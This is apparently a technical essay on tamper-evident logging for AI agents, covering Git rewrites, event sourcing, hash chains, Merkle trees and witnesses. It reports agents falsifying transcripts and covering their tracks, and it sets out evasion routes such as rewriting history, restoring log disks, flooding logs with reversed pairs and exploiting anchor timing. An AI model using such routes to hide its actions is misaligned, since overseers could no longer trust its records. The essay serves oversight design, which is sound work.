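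Kerviel therefore chose kinds of trades that the bank checked late. It didn't seek confirmation of a trade with a distant start date until a few days before that date, and it reconciled trades with one of its own subsidiaries only once a month. He cancelled each fictitious trade before the check and replaced it with a new one. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades. He hid profits in a similar way, with accounting corrections that staff checked only at the end of the month. One correction, entered on 21 August 2007 and removed on 31 August, lowered his apparent profit by an average of €343.5 million.

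The bank's staff mostly followed their procedures, but the procedures dealt with trades still in the system. No control covered cancelled or modified trades, and the inspectors thought such a control would probably have exposed the fraud. When staff questioned a strange trade, Kerviel could cancel it, which solved their immediate problem.

The inspectors were investigating their own employer, but France's banking regulator reached similar conclusions. In a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), it found that traders on Kerviel's desk had very wide rights to create, modify and delete trades. The bank's internal auditors had already recommended stronger procedures for modifications and cancellations, but the bank had been slow to act. The regulator reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million.

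Kerviel was caught because an old copy of the data still showed trades he had cancelled as active. On 8 January 2008, staff who monitored risk asked him about eight very large trades, which were fictitious. The same day, the finance department received a data file for calculating how much capital the bank had to hold. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the warning disappeared from the risk report, and the staff closed the matter. But on 15 January the finance department ran its calculation from the 8 January file, and the result was far too high. When colleagues asked about it, Kerviel responded with confusing explanations and forged documents, but they kept asking. A call to the supposed other party that weekend revealed that the trades didn't exist.

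Several other records survived and helped the inspectors reconstruct what he had done:

- The trading system kept entries for cancelled trades, and the inspectors compiled their list of 947 from these.
- The email archive contained no trace of messages that Kerviel claimed to have received and had forwarded as proof, which helped the inspectors identify seven forgeries.
- Outside institutions that held the bank's futures had their own records of its positions, which the inspectors compared with those in the trading system.

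They also found a way to use the missing trades as evidence. For a given past date, write E_then for the exposure that the bank calculated at the time, and E_now for the exposure that it gets by repeating the calculation after the cancellations. The original figure includes the fictitious trades and the new one doesn't, so

E_now − E_then = the exposure that the fictitious trades hid

If Kerviel really bought €1 billion of futures and entered a fictitious sale of the same amount, E_then would be zero and E_now would be €1 billion. The inspectors used this comparison to find the portfolios most likely to contain fictitious trades. An overseer could do the same with an agent's work by saving each day's reports and later recalculating them from the current data. This works only if the agent can't change the saved reports.

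The inspectors couldn't always tell from the surviving entries why Kerviel had cancelled a trade. In 358 of the 947, the field for the other party was empty, and the inspectors accepted that a few of these may have been typing errors he had corrected. They also couldn't be sure their list was complete.

### When the undo tool rewrites history

Some tools undo a change by replacing or deleting the history that contains it. The most important for coding agents is Git, which most programmers use to store versions of their code. Each saved version, called a commit, has an author, a date and a message, so many teams treat the list of commits as their record of who changed what.

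Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and from the identifier of the commit before it. Nobody can therefore alter an old commit and keep its identifier, but a user can make a replacement and rebuild everything after it. Suppose that a repository, the store that holds a project's files and history, contains commits 1, 2 and 3, and the agent made a mistake in commit 2. The agent can replace commit 2 with a corrected commit 4. Commit 3 was built on commit 2, so Git also has to replace it with a new commit 5. The history changes from

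1, 2, 3 to 1, 4, 5

A shared server normally rejects a history that doesn't continue the one it has, but a user with enough permission can override this with a forced update. The new history breaks the prefix rule, since 1, 2, 3 is not the beginning of 1, 4, 5. It is still a valid Git history, so only somebody who kept the old commits or their identifiers can tell that anything is missing. The old commits may remain for some weeks on the computer where the agent made the change, until Git deletes them.

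In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) measured how often people rewrite public histories by comparing copies from Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly visits public repositories and keeps what it finds. Of the 111 million repositories it had visited at least twice, 1.22 million (1.1%) had lost at least one commit between visits. The true number must be higher, because this method misses any commit that appears and disappears between two visits.

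Many of these changes are routine. About 38% were on branches for proposed changes, which programmers often tidy before anyone accepts them, and nearly 10% came from a bot that updates software components. But 11% were on main branches, which other people expect to stay stable. In 13% of the altered commits that the researchers classified, the files stayed the same and only details such as the author, date or message changed. Auditors rely on these details to establish who did what and when.

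People also rewrite history to hide leaked secrets. Rapaport and colleagues found about 75,000 repositories from which someone had removed files with names that suggest passwords or private keys. Someone may already have copied the secret, so the owner has to replace it anyway. After that, rewriting the history does little except remove the evidence of the leak. Few people can detect the change. An automated build system that downloads a fresh copy each time, for example, has no older copy to compare it with.

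Release tags have a similar weakness. A tag is a name, such as "v2.1", that points to one commit, and a forced update can make it point to another. Suppose an agent releases faulty code as v2.1, fixes the fault and moves the tag to the corrected commit. Both commits may still be in the repository, but an investigator who downloads v2.1 to find out what customers were running before the fix will get the corrected code.

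File systems can lose history in a rollback too. ZFS, a file system common on servers, lets an administrator keep snapshots. Suppose it has snapshots from 09:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and an agent corrupts the customer records at 10:30. To roll back to 09:00, ZFS has to destroy the two later snapshots, including the one from 11:00 that shows what the agent did. The rollback fails unless the user adds an option to allow this, but an agent with an administrator's rights can add it. Copying the old customer records out of the 09:00 snapshot would repair the damage just as well and keep the later snapshots.

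### What is known about AI agents hiding their actions

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), the security firm Asymmetric Security reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to Australian government websites, but the firm could not determine whether the agents did so deliberately.

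The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can falsify their transcripts in some circumstances. Their ability to do so depends partly on their permissions. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests, The Straits Times reported. Those failures are reassuring about the logs in those tests, but they offer little reassurance to a company whose agent can restore the disk that holds its log, because that agent wouldn't need to break into anything to change the log.

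It is much less clear how often agents do this. The 7% comes from agents that had already joined an unsanctioned message board, so it isn't an estimate for agents that pay bills or write code in an ordinary office, where the rate could be far lower. But an investigator who counts falsified transcripts will miss any that an agent falsified well enough, so it is hard to put an upper limit on the rate from transcripts alone.

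Intent is even harder to establish, because an agent can remove the same records innocently, for example by deleting temporary files to tidy up. In the Hugging Face case, METR had the agents' written reasoning, which showed that they were trying to satisfy an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their transcripts. The falsification was deliberate, and although its immediate target was a grading program, overseers have to rely on the same transcripts, so it could mislead them too.

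METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator of a suspicious rollback would also want to know who asked for it, whether the agent knew that the restored data included the log, and whether it told anyone afterwards. If the harness kept the only record of the agent's instructions and reasoning on the disk that the agent restored, the rollback will also have erased the evidence needed to answer these questions.

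## Recording an undo as a new entry

Bookkeepers faced this problem long before computers. When they find a wrong entry, they leave it in place and add another that cancels it. An undo that works this way can still change the working state, but it adds an entry to the log instead of removing any.

### Reversing entries

Suppose the company had 50,000 dollars in the bank before the agent paid Marlow Packaging by mistake. Marlow Packaging refunds the money the next day, and the company then pays Marlow Paper. The company's ledger, its list of money in and out, has four lines:

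| Line | What happened | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening balance | | 50,000 |
| B | Paid Marlow Packaging for invoice 4471 | −12,000 | 38,000 |
| C | Refund from Marlow Packaging, reverses line B | +12,000 | 50,000 |
| D | Paid Marlow Paper for invoice 4471 | −12,000 | 38,000 |

If somebody deletes the mistake and its refund instead, two lines remain:

| Line | What happened | Amount | Balance |
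|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening balance | | 50,000 |
| D | Paid Marlow Paper for invoice 4471 | −12,000 | 38,000 |

Both ledgers end at 38,000 dollars, so nobody can tell them apart by the balance. But the bank's statement lists three transfers, and the short ledger has only one. The short ledger also doesn't show why Marlow Paper was paid a day late. If the company had paid Marlow Paper without waiting for the refund, its balance would have fallen to 26,000 dollars. If another payment had bounced that day as a result, an accountant couldn't have found the cause in the short ledger.

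A reversing entry doesn't move money. If the accountant adds line C when asking for the refund, the ledger will show 50,000 dollars while the bank holds 38,000. Until the money arrives, the company should record that Marlow Packaging owes it 12,000 dollars.

Accountants usually reverse the whole of a wrong entry instead of adjusting part of it. Greg Young, a programmer, explains why in *Whoops, I Did It Again*, a chapter of *Versioning in an Event Sourced System* (2017). If a clerk transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000, sending $9,000 back fixes the balance. Sending back all $10,000 and then transferring $1,000 takes one more entry, but later readers of the ledger can see what the clerk meant to do. A partial correction makes that hard to work out when the numbers are less convenient or there are six accounts instead of two.

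Keeping the mistaken entry also helps if the correction turns out to be wrong. Dudycz (2026), in *Fixing bugs in Event Sourcing is hard, for real?*, imagines a hotel whose booking software overcharges some guests for tourist tax. The developers recalculate and overwrite the totals of 1,240 reservations, though only about 900 were wrong. The recalculation also raises the room price for roughly 400 guests to a newer rate. One guest's total rises from 1,526 to 1,676 when it should have fallen to 1,501. The developers can't easily repair this, because they have overwritten the old totals and the only timestamp from which they could have estimated when each guest booked. If they had added correcting entries instead, they could have gone back to the original figures and tried again.

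A correction needs two dates, one for when the change took effect and one for when the system learned of it. Martin Fowler's *Reversal Adjustment* (2006) gives the example of an electricity company that records 50 kilowatt-hours for a customer's use in March and learns on 1 June that the figure should have been 80. The company adds entries of −50 and +80, both for March. Kent Beck, in *eventual business consistency*, recommends storing both dates. The company can then work out that the customer used 80 kilowatt-hours in March and that in April it believed the figure was 50. Société Générale's inspectors needed the bank's old reports to make this kind of comparison.

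Some accounting software deletes wrong entries and replaces them with correct ones, a method Fowler (2005) describes in *Replacement Adjustment*. Users can often change entries only until a certain date, such as the end of the month. An agent that can use this method could make a payment and delete the record of it on the same day.

### Event sourcing

Event sourcing applies the bookkeepers' rule to a whole program. As Fowler (2005) explains in *Event Sourcing*, every change to the program's state has to start as an event, and the program stores the events in order. It can then compute the state by applying them one at a time:

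Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth event and f is the rule for applying an event to the state before it. For a bank balance, f is addition, and the four lines of the ledger give 50,000 − 12,000 + 12,000 − 12,000 = 38,000. Stopping after line B gives the balance just after the mistake.

An undo is one more event. In the payments agent's log, entry 4 marked invoice 4471 as paid. If entry 5 marks it as unpaid, then

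S₅ = f(S₄, e₅) = S₃

L₅ = L₄ followed by e₅

The accounts database is back where it was before the agent marked the invoice, and the log still begins with the same four entries.

An event has to contain enough information for someone to reverse it. Fowler contrasts "add $10 to Martin's account", which a program can reverse by subtracting 10, with "set Martin's account to $110", which it can't reverse without knowing the old balance. The program can also load an earlier snapshot and reapply the events between it and the mistake, though this is slower if there are many events.

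Replaying old events is risky if some of them sent messages or money. Fowler solves this by putting a gateway between the program and every outside service. During a replay, the gateway sends nothing. It also stores the responses to earlier queries, so a replay in late December of an event from 5 December uses that day's exchange rate.

Agents need this more than ordinary programs do because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores each model response as an event and reuses it in a replay instead of calling the model again. Each event also records who or what produced it and can point to the event that triggered it. In a demonstration where the system wrote investment memos on three companies, the log had 671 events, including those for 103 model calls. A reader could trace a claim in a memo back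 to the model call that produced it.

In ESAA, a design for coding agents (dos Santos Filho, 2026), the agents can't write to the log or the project. They submit proposed changes to an ordinary program, which checks and applies them and writes the log. No agent can reopen a finished task. If somebody finds a defect, the program adds a report and starts a new task to fix it, so the record of the faulty work survives. Dos Santos Filho tried this on two projects, the larger with 50 tasks and four agents, and the program never had to reject a proposal in either. The trials therefore show that cooperative agents can work within the rules, but they provide little evidence about agents that try to get around them. The larger project also stopped logging each file change separately, on the grounds that a reader could infer it from the other events, though an auditor would prefer to have the file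 changes in the log.

Amazon's *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a harness keeps a log for each agent and is the only program that writes to it. If a user rewinds an agent, the harness restores the files and adds an entry for the rewind. For example, if record 7 is a rewind that cancels record 6, the model no longer sees record 6 when it continues, but an overseer can read both. Git eventually deletes the old file contents needed for the rewind, so the log outlasts them.

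### When later events depended on the mistake

Undoing an old event is harder if it led to other events. Suppose the company trusts any supplier it has paid more than $10,000, and lets the agent pay a trusted supplier's invoices without a clerk's approval. The mistaken payment makes Marlow Packaging a trusted supplier. That afternoon, it sends its own invoice for $3,000, and the agent pays it at once.

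The company could compensate for the mistake by getting the 12,000 dollars back and recording the refund. Or it could replay the history without the mistaken payment. The results differ, even leaving aside the payment still due to Marlow Paper:

| | Balance | Marlow Packaging | The 3,000-dollar invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 35,000 | Trusted | Paid |
| After compensation | 47,000 | Trusted | Paid |
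| In a replay without the mistake | 50,000 | Not trusted | Waiting for a clerk |

Compensation gives the right balance but leaves Marlow Packaging with a status it got by accident. The replay removes the status, but its balance doesn't match the bank's, because Marlow Packaging did receive the 3,000 dollars. In *Parallel Model*, Fowler calls the result of leaving out an event an "alternate reality". If the company replaced its accounts with the replay, it would lose the record of a real payment.

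The company can safely use the replay as a checklist. Fowler's *Retroactive Event* recommends building the corrected history separately and comparing the messages the system sent with those it would have sent. Here the comparison would turn up both payments to Marlow Packaging, and a person could then decide whether to ask for the 3,000 dollars back as well. The company would record each correction and the decision to reject the payment as new events, and the rejected payment would stay in the log.

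A replay works better when the later events are only calculations. In one of Young's examples, a trader buys 100 shares at $88.90 and another 100 at $88.95, then sells 100 at $88.98. The firm counts the newest shares as sold first, so it records a profit of $3. Later it learns that the purchase at $88.95 was invalid, so the trader must have sold the shares bought at $88.90, for a profit of $8. The system goes back to the last time the trader held no shares, recalculates from there without the invalid purchase, and adds the new figures to the log after the old ones. To see why the profit changed, the trader can follow the link from the new figure to the invalid purchase.

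Financial databases have to allow for information that arrives late. TigerBeetle's *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026) describes a broker that learns on Wednesday that a stock split four-for-one on Monday. The broker must change a customer's holding from 25 shares to 100 and correct every calculation since Monday that used the old number.

A later event may also be a manual correction. In another of Dudycz's hotel examples, a guest complains about a total of 896, and an employee lowers it to 839, which includes a discount to make up for the trouble. Four days later, the developers recalculate all the affected totals. The pricing rules give 881 for this guest, so a program that applied them to every reservation would cancel the discount. Dudycz's program skips any reservation that someone has corrected since the error and lists it for a person to check.

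Replaying even a complete log can produce a false history if the replay program has changed. Suppose the payments agent's log contained only the search for "Marlow", and the company then fixed the search. A replay would find Marlow Paper and wrongly show that the agent had chosen the right supplier. For this reason, Verraes (2019), in *Eventsourcing Patterns*, recommends storing decisions as events. Entry 2 in the agent's actual log does this by recording the supplier the agent selected.

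### How databases log their own undo

A database's ROLLBACK command can remove a row from an audit table, but doing so usually lengthens the database's internal recovery log. When the database undoes a change, it adds a compensation log record describing the undo, a method best known from Mohan, Haderle and colleagues' *ARIES* (1992).

Suppose a transaction makes three changes to the accounts, undoes two of them and then continues. With a prime (′) for each compensation record, the log reads 1, 2, 3, 3′, 2′, 4, 5:

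| Record | Change | Next change to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark invoice 4471 as paid | |
| 2 | Set the payee to Marlow Packaging | |
| 3 | Lower the balance from 50,000 to 38,000 | |
| 3′ | Raise the balance from 38,000 to 50,000 | 2 |
| 2′ | Clear the payee | 1 |
| 4 | Set the payee to Marlow Paper | |
| 5 | Lower the balance from 50,000 to 38,000 | |

The last column matters if the machine crashes, say just after the database has saved record 3′. The transaction never finished, so the database has to undo all of it when it restarts. Record 3′ points to record 2, so the database undoes changes 2 and 1 and doesn't undo change 3 again. It also never undoes a compensation record. Some of the systems that Mohan and colleagues compared with ARIES could undo the same change several times, or undo an undo, after repeated crashes. The researchers reported that this had caused severe problems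 for customers.

Databases still work this way. HCL Software's *Transactions That Are Rolled Back* explains that its Informix database writes a compensation record for every log record it rolls back.

These logs exist to repair the database, so they make poor audit trails. They record changes to stored data, but not why somebody wanted an undo or who approved it. The database may also discard old records once it has a suitable backup and no longer needs them to recover from a damaged disk, so they may be gone by the time an auditor needs them.

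### What an undo entry should contain

An overseer should be able to read an undo entry and find out what the undo changed, who wanted it and what remains to be done. Suppose a clerk notices the mistaken payment at 09:40 and asks the agent to undo it. The harness could write this as entry 5:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entries to reverse | 3 (payment) and 4 (invoice marked as paid) |
| Times | Mistake at 09:04, undo at 09:40 |
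| Requester | Payments agent, at the clerk's request |
| Approver | Finance manager |
| Reason | Entry 2 selected the wrong supplier |
| Reversed | Entry 4; the invoice is unpaid again |
| Not reversed | Entry 3; Marlow Packaging still has 12,000 dollars |

The link to the original entries lets a reader find the mistake from its correction. Young suggests a general "Cancelled" event that contains either a link to the original event or a full copy of it. A copy takes more space, but it would survive if somebody later deleted the original. Some systems also mark the original entry as reversed, so that nobody reverses it twice. An append-only log doesn't allow changes to old entries, but the harness can prevent a second reversal by searching for later entries that link to the original before it carries out an undo.

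The harness should fill in the requester and the approver from its own login records, because an agent could name a manager who had never seen the request. The reason usually has to come from the person or agent that wants the undo. Dudycz would make the reason mandatory and have automatic corrections follow the same rules as an employee's. A mandatory reason can still mislead. Eisenach and colleagues, discussing requests that a second model reviews, warn that a reason written by a model can leave out where a piece of data came from.

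An engineer could easily forget the last field because the database looks correct once the invoice is unpaid again. Without that field, an overseer might think "undone" means the company has its money back. When the refund arrives, the harness should add a new entry that refers to entry 5. Until then, the company can find the missing money by listing every undo that still has an outstanding effect.

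The harness also has to handle a crash partway through an undo. It can log the undo request before it starts and the result after each step, much as ARIES does. If it crashes after changing the invoice but before requesting the refund, it can use the log to find the next step. For steps that affect outside services, it still has to check with the service whether its request went through.

### Edits and lost meaning

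Event sourcing is a way of organising a program, and it does not stop an administrator who controls the disk from changing the stored events. In *Why can't I update an event?*, another chapter of the book, Young describes a fraud at Autotote, a betting company where he once worked. In 2002, when someone bet on the winners of six races in a row, the company's system left the details of the bet at the track where it was placed until four races were over. A programmer placed a bet, waited for the four results, and edited the stored bet to match them. The bet covered every horse in the last two races, so it had to win. The fraud was discovered because a long shot won the last race, which left the programmer's group with the only winning tickets, worth about $3.1 million.

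Young argues that after a single permitted edit, nobody can trust the rest of the log. He considers a log credible only if it can reproduce the current state. This test would catch the deletion of line B alone from the ledger, because the balance would come out 12,000 dollars too high, but not the deletion of lines B and C together, since they cancel out. An undo therefore leaves a pair of entries that is unusually easy to remove unnoticed. Detecting the removal requires a comparison with the bank's statement or a method such as a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it.

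Event stores often also include ways to delete old events. Young describes deleting a whole stream (the events for one account, for example) as safe, and suggests it for cases such as a failed import of data into a new system. Here, "safe" means that other programs won't fail because they read a half-edited history. An agent with permission to delete streams could still remove the history of an account that it had misused. In L3M, an agent with an unrestricted shell can reach the repository that holds the logs, so protecting them depends on not giving the agent such a shell.

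Entries can also lose their meaning even if nobody changes them. In *General Versioning Concerns*, Young gives the example of a thermostat that records 27 degrees three times and then 80.6 degrees twice. The room may have become dangerously hot, or somebody may have switched the thermostat from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A payments log has the same problem if a new software version starts storing amounts in cents. An auditor who doesn't know about the switch could read a $12,000 payment as $1.2 million. Each entry should therefore include the unit, or at least the format version.

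Snapshots cause a similar loss. To avoid reapplying every event each time it starts, a program can save its state after event 990 and continue from there. The snapshot contains only what the program needed at the time. If it stores each supplier's total but not the separate payments, an investigator can't work out which payment went astray. The program can build a more detailed snapshot from the original events, unless somebody has deleted them to save space.

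### Burying evidence in volume

Adding an entry for every undo can make the log too long to read. Fowler notes that reversing an entry and posting the correct one leaves three entries instead of one. Users find the cancelled pairs a nuisance, so he advises programmers to provide a view that hides them. That view suits someone reading an electricity bill, but an overseer using it on an agent's log would miss that the agent briefly had access to the payroll, because granting the access and removing it form a cancelled pair.

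Showing all the pairs doesn't help much if there are thousands of them. If an agent's log contains n pairs, of which one matters, and an overseer reads k of them chosen at random, the chance of finding the important one is

k / n

If a log contains 100 pairs, each a change and its undo, and a reviewer has time to read 20 chosen at random, the chance of reading any particular pair is 20%. With 2,000 pairs, it is 1%. An agent that wanted to hide a change could therefore make and reverse many harmless ones. An honest agent can also fill the log this way, especially a repair agent like the one in STRATUS.

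Overseers can do better by choosing which pairs to read. What the agent did between a change and its reversal usually matters more than the change itself. The harness could list a pair first if, in that interval, the agent sent something outside the company, read confidential data or used a permission it later gave up. In the payroll case, the overseer would see the salary request between the two permission changes. A summary that leaves out the other pairs should at least include their number, so that an overseer notices if an agent that normally reverses five changes a day reverses 500.

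An agent that knows the sorting rule can try to defeat it by sending harmless messages between many of its changes and their reversals, which moves all of those pairs to the top of the list. The company could require a person's approval once an agent has reversed a set number of changes. That would make flooding the log slower and easier to notice, but it would also interrupt a repair agent that had good reason to keep trying.

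## Detecting changes to a log

An auditor can check whether anybody has altered the payments agent's log by storing a 32-byte cryptographic hash of it. Comparing the log with a full copy would also work, but the company would have to send the auditor every entry, including confidential ones, and the auditor would have to store them all.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length value called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32 bytes, which programs usually display as 64 digits and letters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing "Packaging" to "Paper" gives an unrelated hash. The function must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise a forger might be able to swap a true entry for a false one without changing the hash.

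The harness has to turn an entry into the same bytes every time, because "12000" and "12,000.00" have different hashes even though they are the same amount. Formats for tamper-evident logs therefore fix details such as field order and number formatting.

### Hash chains

A hash chain computes the hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the ith entry, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. For the Marlow log, this gives

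h₁ = H(h₀, read invoice 4471)

h₂ = H(h₁, selected Marlow Packaging)

h₃ = H(h₂, paid 12,000 dollars to Marlow Packaging)

h₄ = H(h₃, marked invoice 4471 as paid)

The harness stores each hash beside its entry. The newest hash, h₄, is the log head, a short digest that commits to every entry so far. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

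Suppose a clerk changes the payee in entry 3 to Marlow Paper. Write h₃′ and h₄′ for the hashes that follow from the false entry. What the auditor finds depends on how much the clerk replaces:

| What the clerk replaces | Stored hashes | First entry that fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 3 |
| Entry 3 and its hash | h₁, h₂, h₃′, h₄ | 4 |
| Entry 3 and every hash from there on | h₁, h₂, h₃′, h₄′ | None |

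The check also fails if a clerk swaps two entries or removes some from the middle without recomputing the hashes. It would therefore detect the deletion of both a payment and its refund, even though the final balance stays the same.

The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. The formula is public, and a computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds, so anyone who controls the whole log can produce a false version that passes every check. Only an auditor who kept the original h₄ can see that the head has changed.

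Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the clerk deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining entries and their hashes are still correct, and h₂ is the proper head of a two-entry log. Restoring the log from a 09:03 backup has the same result, so a hash chain alone doesn't expose an improper undo.

In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge both weaknesses in their software, which screens AI agents' plans for editing human genomes. Its audit log is a hash chain, and the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. They conclude that the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. The program can compare the log with a head and an entry count stored elsewhere, but users must arrange that storage themselves.

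### Keys that the harness erases

A secret key makes recomputing the chain harder. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag, similar to a hash, that only somebody with the key can compute. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) uses a chain of MACs to store people's decisions about whether a halted agent may continue, and states that any deletion breaks the chain. Deleting entries from the middle does break it, but a chain with its last entries missing is still valid.

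The larger difficulty is that the harness needs the key to write entries, so an attacker who takes over its machine gets the key too. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy in 1997. The harness uses a new key for each entry and erases the old one. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey combined this idea with a hash chain in a design they published in 1999. In simplified form, the harness computes a tag t for each entry and then the next key K:

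tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The company gives the first key, K₁, to the auditor before the agent starts work. The auditor can compute every later key from it. Nobody can compute an earlier key from a later one, because a hash function is infeasible to reverse.

Suppose an attacker takes over the harness at 09:06, after entry 4. The only key on the machine is K₅. To change the payee in entry 3, the attacker would need a new tag made with K₃, which the harness erased two minutes earlier. The attacker can still delete entries 3 and 4, but can't then continue the log, because the next entry would be the third and would also need K₃. The log would have to stop at 09:03, which an auditor would notice if the agent was obviously still working at noon.

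The method doesn't protect anything written after the takeover. With K₅, the attacker can compute K₆ and all the keys after it, and write false entries with valid tags. An agent that gained control of the harness before making a forbidden payment could therefore log a false description of that payment.

The auditor can forge entries too, because anyone with K₁ can compute all the other keys. This matters little if the company trusts the auditor, but a court might not accept the tags as proof of what the company recorded. A digital signature avoids this problem because only the signer has the private key needed to create it, and everyone else checks it with a public key.

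Undo causes another problem because a snapshot can preserve a key that the harness later erases. If an administrator takes a snapshot of the harness's machine at 09:03, after entry 2, the snapshot contains K₃. Anyone who can read or restore the snapshot can rewrite entries 3 and 4 with valid tags. The company therefore has to keep the current key where neither the agent's undo nor the backup system can copy it, such as on a separate hardware device.

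### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the hashes of that entry and every later one, up to the head. In a log with a million entries, checking an early one means going through nearly the whole log.

A Merkle tree needs far less. It computes the hash of each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. For the four entries in the Marlow log, write a for the hash of a single entry and b for the hash of a pair:

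b₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂)

b₃₄ = H(a₃, a₄)

r₄ = H(b₁₂, b₃₄)

The root r₄ is the log head, and it depends on all four entries.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the company wants to prove to a bank, which already has r₄, that entry 3 records a payment to Marlow Packaging. It sends the bank entry 3, a₄ and b₁₂. The bank computes a₃ from the entry, combines a₃ with a₄ to get b₃₄, and then combines b₁₂ with b₃₄. If the result is r₄, entry 3 is in the log. The bank never sees the other entries, but if one is short and predictable, the bank might guess it and check the guess against the entry's hash. The harness can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry.

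The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with k levels of pairing has room for 2ᵏ entries, and a million entries need 20 levels, because

2¹⁹ = 524,288 and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more hash. Zhang (*Right to History*, 2026) built a logging system for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

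A consistency proof shows that an older log is a prefix of a newer one, which is the rule that an improper undo breaks. Suppose the auditor stored the head at 09:03, when the log had two entries. That head was b₁₂. At 09:05 the log has four entries and the head is r₄. The company sends the auditor b₃₄, and the auditor checks that

H(b₁₂, b₃₄) = r₄

If somebody had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of b₁₂, and the company could not feasibly find a value of b₃₄ that made the equation true. The auditor therefore learns that the first two entries are unchanged without reading them. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

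In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors use both kinds of proof. They challenge the logging machine to prove that particular entries are still present and that the log is consistent with the heads they saw earlier. According to Crosby and Wallach's slides, their prototype in 2009 could add more than 1,750 entries a second and answer more than 8,000 such challenges a second. An overseer today would have little reason to skip the checks to save computing time.

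The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a certificate authority has vouched for the site, so an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can help someone impersonate a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162), an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a system of public logs in which anyone can look for suspect certificates and audit the logs themselves. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator issues a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. The specification treats failure to provide one as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

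Website owners have a reason to monitor certificate logs, since a false certificate could harm them directly. Few outsiders have a similar reason to monitor a company's payments log, so the company or its regulator would have to appoint someone to do it.

### Anchors, witnesses and split views

All these checks need an old log head to compare with, stored where the log's writer can't change it. An anchor is a copy of the head held by a party the writer doesn't control. The company could send the head to its auditor every ten minutes, or publish it. After that, nobody can rewrite the entries that head covers without causing a mismatch.

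A witness goes further by storing the last head it signed and signing a new one only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. If an administrator restores the Marlow log from four entries to two, the harness cannot produce a valid proof, so the witness does not sign. Because the witness sees only hashes, its signature shows only that the log still begins with the entries covered by its earlier signatures. Entries could still be false or missing.

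When different people hold anchors, the writer can still show them different logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the company shows its auditor a log in which entry 3 pays Marlow Paper, and shows Marlow Packaging the true log when it asks for the refund. The first two entries are the same in both. As long as the company keeps extending both versions, each reader will receive valid consistency proofs, so neither can discover the deception alone.

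People who have been shown different versions of a log can discover this by comparing heads. If two heads for logs of the same length differ, at least one must be false, and if the company signed both, the signatures prove the deception to anyone else. Zhang's system exports its heads so that people can compare them, but it doesn't yet compare them itself. Zhang also excludes attackers with full control of the computer, who could stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

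Readers can avoid having to find one another if they accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed. Suppose there are n witnesses and a head needs k signatures. Two conflicting heads would need 2k signatures between them, so the number of witnesses who signed both would be at least

2k − n

An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads. With five witnesses and four required signatures, a split view therefore requires at least three dishonest witnesses. If only three signatures are required, one dishonest witness is enough.

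### The exposed window

Entries written since the last anchor have no outside protection. If an agent takes r actions a minute and the company anchors the log every T minutes, the number of exposed entries can reach

r × T

With 50 actions a minute and an anchor every 10 minutes, someone who controls the log can rewrite up to 500 recent entries. The average is about 250, because the number falls to zero at each anchor and then climbs again. If an anchor takes time to arrive, the entries written during the delay can also be rewritten.

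An attacker can exploit a predictable schedule, as Kerviel did at Société Générale. Suppose the company anchors the log at 09:00 and 09:10. An agent that has gained control of it could make a forbidden payment at 09:01 and have nine minutes to replace the entry.

Before its most dangerous actions, such as sending a large payment, the harness could record the request, anchor the head and wait for confirmation. An attacker who took over the log afterwards could not remove the request without detection. The wait would delay each action, so this suits a few transfers a day better than 50 actions a minute.

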